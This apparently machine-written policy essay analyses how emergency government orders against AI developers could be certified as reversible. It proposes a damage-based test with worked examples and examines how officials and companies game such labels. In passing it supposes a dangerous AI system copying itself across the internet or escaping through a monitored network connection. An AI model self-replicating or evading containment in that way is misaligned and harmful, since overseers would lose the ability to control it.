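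An "is informed" letter is the fastest of these tools. Officials can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can appeal inside the department but has few arguments in court besides constitutional ones. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic was an export control of this general kind. LawAI, a legal research organization, criticizes it as an improvised use of powers not designed for AI, with no due process for the company.

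The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does the most to make orders easy to undo. Besides setting time limits, the July text requires each order to state the criteria for lifting it and any fix that would remove the danger. A company can apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so a company might wait 45 days for review on any other grounds.

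None of the five texts defines or requires reversibility. The FRONTIER Act comes close to guaranteeing legal reversibility, but it doesn't address what position the company will be in when the order ends.

### A definition from international law

International law already has a rule about reversible measures. If one country breaks an obligation to another, the injured country may suspend one of its own obligations, such as one under an aviation agreement, until the other complies. This is called a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the limits on countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 49, countermeasures shall, "as far as possible," allow the country to resume performing the suspended obligation later.

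"As far as possible" is weaker than "reversible". According to the Commission's commentary, a country with several lawful and effective countermeasures should pick one that lets it resume meeting its obligation, but if only one would work, the country may use it even though some effects will be permanent. The International Court of Justice was stricter in a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, where it said that a countermeasure must be reversible. But it found Slovakia's diversion of the river disproportionate and didn't rule on whether the diversion was reversible.

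Article 49 also concerns only legal reversibility, to use the term applied to AI orders. It covers the obligation and not the damage, so the country has complied once the aviation agreement resumes, even if an airline went bankrupt in the meantime.

Both standards would be useful in a law on AI emergencies. The law could let officials issue an order quickly on weak evidence only if the order meets the strict definition, which limits lasting damage. The weaker rule could cover every other order, so that officials who have to do something irreversible still choose the option that does the least permanent harm.

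### Five possible certifiers

The certifier only has to decide whether the company can recover from the order, not whether the AI system is dangerous. That requires both technical and financial knowledge.

| Certifier | What it knows | Speed | What it could gain from a wrong answer | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing official | The threat, but little about the company's contracts | Minutes | Freedom to issue the order it prefers | A judge |
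| Judge | The law, and whatever the two sides submit | A day or two at best, often weeks | Very little | An appeals court |
| Technical agency | Models and clusters, but little about finance | Hours, if it has staff on duty | Favor with the department it belongs to | The head of its department, or a judge |
| Independent panel on call | Both, with the right members and a prepared file | Hours | Future appointments or consulting work | A judge |
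| The company | Nearly everything | Minutes | Escape from the order | Any of the others, later |

Neither officials nor the company should certify that an order is reversible, because they have the strongest reasons to give a wrong answer. An official who wants to act quickly would be tempted to call almost any order reversible, and a company could block every order by predicting that it would be ruined. The company still has to supply most of the facts, preferably with a penalty for false information.

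Judges are the most neutral certifiers, but they are too slow for the first hours. They are better placed to correct another certifier afterwards, when they can compare its forecast with what happened.

A technical agency looks attractive because it could keep engineers on duty. One candidate in the United States is CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposal to require testing of AI models, warns that CAISI would need the staff and tools to keep up with every major release before such a requirement had real force. It also suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

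CAISI would be independent of the developers but not of the officials, because it belongs to the department that issued the June 2026 order and would issue orders under the FRONTIER Act. That bill makes the secretary consult the under secretary for AI security but explicitly doesn't require the under secretary to agree. A proposal described by the California Legislative Analyst's Office has a similar problem. It would create a state commission that both issues emergency orders and certifies independent evaluators, so the evaluators would depend on the body whose orders they might have to question.

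An independent panel is probably the best choice. The EU has built part of one for testing models. Under the July regulation, the Commission can keep a standing list of experts and appoint them without a new selection procedure. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the past 12 months, and the company being tested can object to an expert. Experts can get as much access to a model as the developer's employees have. A panel that certified orders would also need to see contracts, cash balances and upcoming deadlines, which the regulation doesn't mention.

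Panel members would still face pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, Lost Coast Outpost reports. California's experts suggest that the state could assign auditors instead of letting the companies choose them. That removes the pressure to please the companies, but experts who want the state to choose them again may avoid contradicting it. Fixed terms that can't be renewed would help with both problems.

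Members may also fear lawsuits from a company that collapses or from victims of a delayed shutdown. The FRONTIER Act protects its licensed auditors from nearly all such claims. A panel would need similar protection, though this would also give members less reason to be careful.

### A test based on duration and target

The same pause can be harmless for three days and ruinous for three months, so a certifier can't judge an order by its type alone. It could call an order reversible if the order meets three requirements for its full stated length:

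1. Engineers can restart whatever the order stops, and have rehearsed doing so.
2. The company's money outlasts both the order and any delay in new funding.
3. The expected lasting damage stays below a fixed limit, such as 1% of the company's yearly sales.

The 1% limit is a political choice, and lawmakers could reasonably pick another number. To apply it, the certifier needs an estimate:

lasting damage = losses during the order + one year of sales to customers who leave for good

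A hypothetical developer has sales of $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year. Its limit is $365 million. It has more than a year of cash and a rehearsed restart plan, so only the third requirement is in doubt. In this example, customers who lose service wait two weeks, after which 1% of the interrupted business leaves for good each day.

**A 72-hour pause of one training run** would idle chips that cost $10 million a day. The new model would arrive three days late, losing the extra $5 million it would have earned each day. Repeating two hours of lost training would cost about $1 million. The total is $46 million, or 0.1% of yearly sales, so the order passes easily. The pause could last 24 days and stay under the limit.

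A 30-day order isolates a shared cluster that handles $20 million of the developer's daily sales. Other companies rent the rest of the cluster. The power stays on, so training continues inside. After two days the developer has moved 80% of its customers on the cluster to machines elsewhere, which takes $6 million a day of computing away from research. Customers worth $4 million a day can't move. Over 30 days the developer loses $152 million of sales and $168 million of research computing. By then 16% of the customers who couldn't move have left for good, which costs another $234 million. The total is $554 million, or 1.5%, so the order fails.

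The certifier would also have to apply the test to the other companies on the cluster. A start-up like the one described earlier couldn't survive a 90-day isolation, but it would survive 30 days with enough money left for about 25 more.

In this scenario, an order forces a company to withdraw a main product for 90 days. The product brings in $40 million a day, and half of its use moves to the company's older models, so the company loses $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion over the 90 days. By the end, 76% of the customers who did not switch to the older models have left for good, which costs the company about $5.5 billion more. The total loss is $7.3 billion, or 20% of yearly sales.

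| Order | Lasting damage | Share of yearly sales | Longest order that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour pause of one training run | $46 million | 0.1% | 24 days |
| 30-day isolation of a shared cluster | $554 million | 1.5% | 22 days |
| 90-day withdrawal of a main product | $7.3 billion | 20% | Just under 15 days |

The rate at which customers leave is a guess, but it doesn't affect two of the three answers. The training pause would pass the test even if it cost seven times as much. The product withdrawal would fail even if every customer came back, because the missed sales alone are 5% of the yearly total. Only the answer for the isolation depends on the details, so a certifier could spend its time on cases like that.

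The June 2026 order provides a rough check of the test. Anthropic missed about $300 million of Fable 5 sales over 18 days. The test would add about $240 million for customers who left after the first two weeks, bringing the total to just under 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, so the order barely passes. The actual damage from lost customers was probably smaller, since Ramp's data show no exodus. But the test leaves out the signal that an order sends to investors and foreign governments. A certifier would have to judge that separately, and it can't be calculated quickly.

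### Conditions that make an order easier to undo

A certifier doesn't have to give a plain yes or no. It could approve an order on condition that officials change how it works.

The least burdensome condition is to give engineers an hour or two to save checkpoints and logs after the network goes down. This would save only about $1 million in the training example, but it matters much more if officials plan to cut the power.

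Keeping some customers connected makes a bigger difference. If officials in the cluster example allow one monitored connection from the third day for the customers who can't move, lasting damage falls from $554 million to $208 million, or 0.6%, and the order passes. But a dangerous system could also escape through that connection, so officials could accept this only if they could inspect everything that crossed it.

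If an order would withdraw a product, the certifier could ask officials to restrict only particular uses or users instead. The FRONTIER Act allows orders that cover only certain people, purposes or means of access. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider milder measures when writing its rules, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. If nine-tenths of the customers who would have lost service could keep using the product, a 90-day order would still fail the test because the company would lose about 2% of yearly sales, but a 50-day order would pass.

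The certifier should also check which other models the order covers. Unless the secretary says otherwise, a FRONTIER Act order extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a company from evading the order by renaming its model. It could also block the successor the company was counting on to win back customers, which would make a long order much more expensive for the company.

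Written criteria for lifting the order matter because, in other industries, companies recovered best when they had a clear way to get restrictions lifted. An outsider should be able to test the criteria. For example, an outsider could test whether "the model refuses the reported technique in 99% of attempts", but not whether "the secretary is satisfied that the model is safe". The certifier could refuse to approve an order that has no testable criteria.

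Finally, officials should have to reconsider the order as losses mount. The FRONTIER Act schedules its decisions by the calendar, and 45 days is about three times as long as the main product could stay offline in the example. A certifier could instead tie the next decision to estimated damage. The company would report its lost sales, cancelled contracts and cash every day, and officials would have to justify the order again once the estimate reached half the limit, which takes nine days in the product example. At the full limit, the order would lose its reversible status, and officials could continue it only by meeting the higher standard of evidence for irreversible orders.

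### What if there is no time to certify?

The obvious objection is that an AI system could keep copying itself across the internet while a panel reads contracts. If certification takes six hours, officials will either skip it or act too late. A rushed certifier may also approve whatever it is asked to.

Officials can avoid most of the delay if the panel classifies types of orders in advance. The panel would study each large developer and decide which orders, up to what length, count as reversible for that company. A pause of one training run for up to a week could probably count as reversible for every large developer, because the margin is so wide. Before classifying an order to isolate a cluster, the panel would need a file on who uses the cluster and how many of them can move. An order to withdraw a main product might count as reversible only if it lasted no more than a few days.

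In an emergency, officials would pick an order from the list and issue it within minutes. The panel could then spend the first days examining any longer order. Officials don't always need to act that fast. They negotiated with Anthropic for hours before the June 2026 order, which would have been long enough for an on-call panel to read a file it already had.

Classifying orders in advance only works if companies have tested their shutdown procedures. California's experts would require large developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. Bureau of AI recommends that organizations record how long a shutdown takes and what else stops working, then practice the shutdown. The same drills could include a restart, which would give the panel measured times instead of the company's estimates.

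The files would go out of date quickly. Withdrawing a product for three days is usually harmless, but it could be very expensive in the week of a share sale or just before a large customer signs a contract. Companies would have to report such dates in advance, and the panel would probably have to update each file every month.

Some emergencies won't fit any order on the list. In those cases, the law should let officials use an unclassified order if they can show strong evidence of danger, but it should treat the order as irreversible until the panel has examined it.

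## Can officials game the reversible label?

Officials can game the reversible label. One federal department kept renewing a 90-day emergency order until it had lasted more than a year, and two other federal agencies used false statements to win sweeping court orders. None of these cases involved AI, but a law that made reversible orders easier to issue would reward the same behavior.

If officials can issue a reversible order on weak evidence and with only light review, they benefit from calling an order reversible. If that label is wrong, the company suffers the harm, most of which appears later. Even honest officials can mislabel an order, because someone who sincerely thinks a model is dangerous will find it easy to believe that 30 days is enough to deal with it and that the company can wait that long without serious harm.

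| Method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Renewing a short order repeatedly | Documented, and a court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority |
| Asking a company to hold back without issuing an order | Documented, but nobody has shown that officials forced the company to agree |
| Giving false facts to a judge who hears only one side | Proven against two agencies |
| Splitting a shutdown into small orders | An opportunity, with no proven abuse |
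| Timing an order to hit a financing | An opportunity, with no proven abuse |
| Setting terms that outlast the order | Documented, but not shown to be abuse |

### Seven 90-day orders in a row

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on May 31, 2025. On May 23, the US Energy Department ordered its owner, Consumers Energy, to keep it running, Utility Dive reports. The department acted under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows temporary emergency orders. Orders that may conflict with environmental law must expire within 90 days, but the department can renew them, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

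The department has renewed the Campbell order six times. It issued the seventh order in the series on November 13, 2026, and EconoTimes' *US Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant available for winter* (2026) reports that it runs until February 12, 2027:

7 × 90 days = 630 days

Each order stayed within the 90-day limit, but together they will have lasted about 21 months. The Department of Energy has issued similar orders for several plants besides Campbell, including one on November 30 described in its *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). Officials could renew an AI order in the same way, even though it would force something to stop, not to keep running.

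Three states and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. In May 2026, the government argued that it alone decides whether an energy emergency exists, according to *What Is an Energy Emergency?* from Inside Climate News. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what kept this power from being "carte blanche." The government's lawyer answered that every order needs substantial evidence but conceded that the law is open-ended, Utility Dive reports.

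On September 11 the D.C. Circuit unanimously ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) quotes Pillard calling the emergency power a "narrow, last-resort backstop." The court's opinion, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), notes that state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure after finding that new power sources would more than replace the plant.

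When the court ruled, the first order had expired more than a year earlier and the sixth was already in force. The department then issued a seventh. Daly (2026) reports in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* that the department disagrees with the ruling and has asked the full court to rehear the case. As of mid-November, the court hadn't decided on that request. An appeals court's ruling usually doesn't take effect while such a request is pending, so the department may not have violated any court order by issuing the seventh. A group of states led by West Virginia supports the department, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

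The department may sincerely believe that the plant is necessary. According to PBS News, its spokeswoman said the emergency orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. She also said Campbell supplied over 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, during severe winter storms. Environmental groups reply that nobody has shown the plant ever prevented an outage. They also objected, in the Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, that the May 2026 renewal "largely parrots the prior orders it renews." *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open.

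Officials could ruin even a rich AI company by repeatedly renewing an order against it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order followed by six 90-day final orders would last 585 days. If the orders shut down the whole company, that would be long enough to use up the cash Anthropic held in September 2026.

The remedy is to count total duration. Take the developer from the certification test, whose limit on lasting damage is $365 million, or 1% of yearly sales. Withdrawing its main product costs it $20 million a day, plus 1% of the affected customers for each day after the first two weeks. A 10-day withdrawal costs $200 million and passes. A second 10-day order would also pass if the certifier looked at it alone, but the two together cost far more:

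20 days × $20 million + 6% × $7.3 billion = $838 million

The $7.3 billion is one year's sales to the affected customers. The total is 2.3% of the company's yearly sales, so a certifier who counted all 20 days would refuse to call the second order reversible. The count also has to include any related order from, say, the past year, because otherwise officials could lift an order for one day and start again.

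A strict cap on total days could force officials to release a system that was still dangerous. It would be better for the cap to end only the order's reversible status, as the damage limit would. Officials would then need stronger evidence to keep the order in place, and they should have it after several weeks of investigation if the danger is real.

Someone new should also approve each renewal, because the person who approved the first order would have to admit a mistake to refuse the second. A judge could decide whether to renew, since the first order has already contained the system and there is time for a hearing.

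### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Officials can avoid the label by asking a company to hold back a product instead of ordering it to. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

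OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), saying it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had told officials about the partners' participation.

The legal basis was weak. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for officials to examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release, but Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the framework was still unfinished. By July 8 the administration had dropped its objections to a wider release, and the public got the model about two weeks after the preview began. A White House official denied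 that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

If that is right, there was no order to classify. Without an order there is no expiry date or right to a hearing, and a court has little to review. A law that limited reversible orders would therefore give officials a reason to make more requests instead of issuing orders.

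Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI. The company had been previewing the model with the government for a month and may have wanted to keep a good relationship. But the request came less than two weeks after the directive that took Anthropic's best models offline, while that directive was still in force. Any company would have thought about what might happen if it refused. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly that the process wasn't optimal.

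This short delay probably did OpenAI little lasting damage. The greater concern is that the practice could become routine without debate. DW reports that OpenAI said it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases."

Lawmakers could require any office that can stop a product to put in writing any request to delay, restrict or withdraw one. Each request would state a reason and lapse after two weeks unless the office issued a formal order. The office would publish the request once secrecy was no longer necessary. The rule should cover only these requests. If it covered every conversation about testing, companies and officials might stop sharing information that helps both.

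### False facts before a judge who hears one side

When a regulator fears that a company will hide its money, it can ask a judge for an order without telling the company. The judge then has to rely on what the regulator says. In August 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sought such an order against Traders Global, the firm behind a currency-trading program called My Forex Funds.

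The CFTC's investigator swore that 31.5 million Canadian dollars had gone to an unidentified account of the firm's owner, Murtuza Kazmi, but the money had gone to Canada's tax authority. Linares (2025), whom the court appointed to investigate, found in *Report and Recommendation of the Special Master* that Ontario's securities regulator had told the CFTC where the money went by email 11 days before the CFTC sued.

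The judge granted the order the day after the CFTC sued. It froze all the company's assets and Kazmi's own, and put in charge a receiver who could suspend the business. In September the CFTC repeated the false claim when Traders Global asked for some of its money. Four days later the company pointed out that the payments carried standard bank codes for taxes. The CFTC conceded that it knew of the error by then at the latest, but didn't correct its sworn statement before the hearing on November 6. At that hearing its investigator gave a false account of when he had learned the truth.

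On November 14, 11 weeks after the freeze began, a judge reduced it to $12.08 million and dismissed the receiver. Traders Global got most of its money back, but the same ruling barred it from seeking customers for My Forex Funds or trading with retail customers. The judge based this ban on preliminary evidence that the company had misled its customers.

Linares concluded in April 2025 that the CFTC had acted willfully and in bad faith, and that its conduct had probably influenced both the freeze and the later ban. Two weeks later, the court adopted his findings and permanently dismissed the case, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Traders Global Group Inc* (2025), more than 20 months after the freeze.

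The dismissal punished the CFTC's misconduct but didn't establish that Traders Global was innocent. Some of the restrictions might have been justified without the false claim, so it's unclear how much of the damage the claim caused. According to Reuters' *CFTC ordered to pay $3.1 million legal tab* (2025), the court later awarded Traders Global more than $3.1 million for its legal costs from seeking sanctions, but that doesn't compensate it for lost customers.

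Linares also describes a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against DEBT Box, a cryptocurrency business. In July 2023 the SEC told a judge that the defendants had closed more than 33 bank accounts, some within the previous 48 hours. In fact, they had closed none in the previous month, and the banks had started half of the 24 closures that did take place. The court found that the SEC had acted in bad faith and that it would not have granted the freeze without the false statements.

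An AI emergency would make this kind of error more likely, because server logs are harder for judges to interpret than bank records. Few judges could tell within an hour whether the logs show a model copying itself. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an official dropped a central technical claim within a week of making it.

Even a short hearing would help. Regulators keep asset freezes secret because a warned company could move its money, but an AI company usually has to know about an order to carry it out. A judge could hear from one of the company's engineers by phone for 15 minutes before deciding. The law could also require officials to correct a false statement within a day of discovering it. In the Traders Global case, that rule would have brought the correction about six weeks earlier.

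### Splitting, timing and lasting terms

**Splitting a shutdown:** Officials could divide one large shutdown into several orders that each look harmless. Suppose the same developer has two shared clusters, each handling $20 million of sales a day. If officials isolate one for 10 days, the developer moves most of the customers to other machines after two days, and the order costs about $120 million. Two such orders, assessed separately, appear to cost $240 million. But if they take effect together and the developer has no other spare machines, neither cluster can take the other's customers:

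2 clusters × 10 days × $20 million = $400 million

That exceeds the $365 million limit. A certifier therefore has to assess all current orders against a company together, including those from different departments, rather than just add up the separate estimates. The Pentagon used two procurement laws against Anthropic in 2026, and the company had to fight them in two courts. This shows how separate measures can keep any single reviewer from judging their combined effect, though it doesn't prove the Pentagon wanted to divide the case.

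An official who wanted to hurt a company could issue an order just before a share sale or a loan. The file that a certifying panel needs would contain those dates, so the panel should keep the dates from officials who issue orders and tell them only whether an order qualifies.

An order issued just before a company raises money does little by itself to prove that officials chose the timing deliberately. If the company raises money once a year, a randomly timed order has about a 4% chance (14/365) of falling in the two weeks before. The real chance may be higher, because companies like to release impressive models before they seek money, and a new model is more likely to cause an emergency. The date officials learned of the danger is stronger evidence. If they knew for six weeks and acted only in the week of the share sale, they should have to explain the delay.

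Officials can use a temporary order to get terms that outlast it, because a company that is losing customers will agree to a lot to get the order lifted. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it made lasting commitments to the government. Sobhan reports that the Commerce Department also kept the option to reimpose its restrictions if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

Some terms are necessary, because officials shouldn't lift an order while the flaw remains. But the 1% test leaves out the cost of those terms. Suppose the developer's main product is offline for 10 days, which costs $200 million, and officials then require monitoring that costs $50 million a year for five years. The total is $450 million, so an order that seemed to pass would fail once the monitoring was counted. The certifier should add the cost of the terms before officials lift the order, and reject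 any term that doesn't address the danger they originally named. Each term should also have an end date.

### Courts sometimes look past labels

US courts have dealt with orders whose names don't match their effects, usually when a party wants to appeal. A party can normally appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, but not a temporary restraining order, because the restraining order is supposed to end within days.

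In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a probationary federal employee won a temporary restraining order against her dismissal. Such orders could then last 10 days, or 20 with an extension, but the judge kept this one in force until a senior official came to testify. The Supreme Court treated the order as a preliminary injunction because it had outlasted the limit. The Court's reasoning is close to the proposal to count an order's total duration.

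In *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), a lower court found some of Texas's electoral districts unlawful and gave the state three business days to say whether it would redraw them. The lower court hadn't formally issued an injunction, but the Supreme Court ruled that the lower court's decisions had the practical effect of one, so Texas could appeal.

In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the case most relevant to reversibility, a judge had temporarily ordered the department to keep paying teacher-training grants it had cancelled. The Supreme Court voted five to four to treat the order as an appealable injunction and suspend it. The majority thought the government was unlikely to get the money back once it had paid.

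These rulings concern judges' own orders and who can appeal them, so they don't settle how a court would treat an emergency order from an AI regulator. In all three cases, a government asked the Court to look past the label, but a company could fairly ask for the same treatment. For example, the June 2026 directive named only foreign nationals but cut off everyone's access to both models, and a certifier should have judged it by that effect.

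Courts can apply similar reasoning to requests. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and asked for their cooperation. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and one distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship. An AI company would have a harder case if the request concerned a security flaw rather than the company's speech.

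### Companies can exaggerate too

A company has an obvious reason to claim that every stop would ruin it, because if the certifier believes this, officials can never use the fast procedure against the company. Such a forecast is hard to disprove in an afternoon, and it can be wrong. Revolution Wind, an offshore wind project, finished its turbines despite missing two deadlines that its lawyers had presented as critical.

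Certifiers can check a company's claims about its losses against what it tells investors and customers. A company seeking protection from an order has a reason to exaggerate its losses to certifiers, but it also has a reason to play them down to investors and customers. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit made this kind of comparison when it cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive that the Pentagon's measures would not affect most customers. The actual losses may fall between the two accounts, since executives also try to sound calm in a crisis.

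A company can also make the danger real. It could run every service on one cluster, never rehearse a restart, or sign contracts that let customers leave after a single day's interruption. Loans are an even easier way to do it. Suppose a company has $600 million in cash and loses $5 million a day during a stop, so it can last 120 days. It then signs a loan that lets the bank demand $450 million if any government stop lasts more than a week:

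($600 million − $450 million) / $5 million = 30 days

A 90-day order that the company could have survived would now bankrupt it. The bank may have had good reasons to want the clause, so the clause doesn't prove that the company meant to shield itself from orders.

US courts can refuse to treat harm as irreparable if a party brought it on itself. In *Caplan v. Fellheimer* (1995), a law firm tried to stop its insurer from settling a lawsuit on its behalf. A federal appeals court refused to count the harm from a settlement as irreparable, because the firm had bought a policy that allowed the insurer to settle. A certifier could similarly assume that a company had taken ordinary precautions, such as rehearsing a restart and keeping some customers' backups on other machines, and ignore any damage those precautions would have prevented.

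This rule removes the reward for being fragile, but a fragile company would still go bankrupt under an order that qualified as reversible. Its employees and customers would suffer because of a contract they never saw. Officials should therefore get a second estimate that includes the self-inflicted damage, and choose a milder order if one would work. Regulators could also require large developers to hold enough cash for a 90-day stop, as banks must hold reserves, though a start-up usually couldn't afford to.

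### Making false claims costly

Officials and companies will be more careful if someone later compares their claims with what happened. Officials should publish their reasons for an order within a few days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They should also publish how long they expect the order to last and how much damage they expect it to do. When they renew an order, they should also explain what they have learned since the last one. If they can only repeat the old text, the new approver has a good reason to refuse.

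After officials lift an order, an auditor who had no part in approving it could check both sides' forecasts at three months and again at a year. These checks would build a record of how accurate each side's forecasts are. Suppose an agency's orders have lasted, on average, twice as long as it forecast, and it asks to withdraw the developer's main product for 10 days. The certifier could test a 20-day order instead, which would fail the test at $838 million. The certifier would similarly scale down the next forecast from a company that had predicted five times its actual losses.

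These corrections mean little until they are based on several cases. Since the auditor can only estimate lasting damage as a range, a forecast should count as wrong only if it falls well outside that range.

Penalties should apply to false statements of fact, not to bad forecasts. A company knows how much cash it has and which customers can move to another cluster, but not how many customers will leave for good. If it risked a fine for every wrong estimate, it would stop giving useful ones. Officials likewise know what evidence they have received but may honestly misjudge what it means.

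Fining an agency is a weak punishment because taxpayers pay. *In a Blow to the CFTC* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the agency also put five of its staff on leave over the Traders Global case. Personal consequences probably deter more, but officials who feared them for honest mistakes might hesitate in a real emergency. The penalties should therefore cover only knowingly false statements and errors that officials discover and leave uncorrected. Proving either requires records of what officials knew at the time. Without the August 2023 email from Ontario, the CFTC's false claim might have looked like carelessness.
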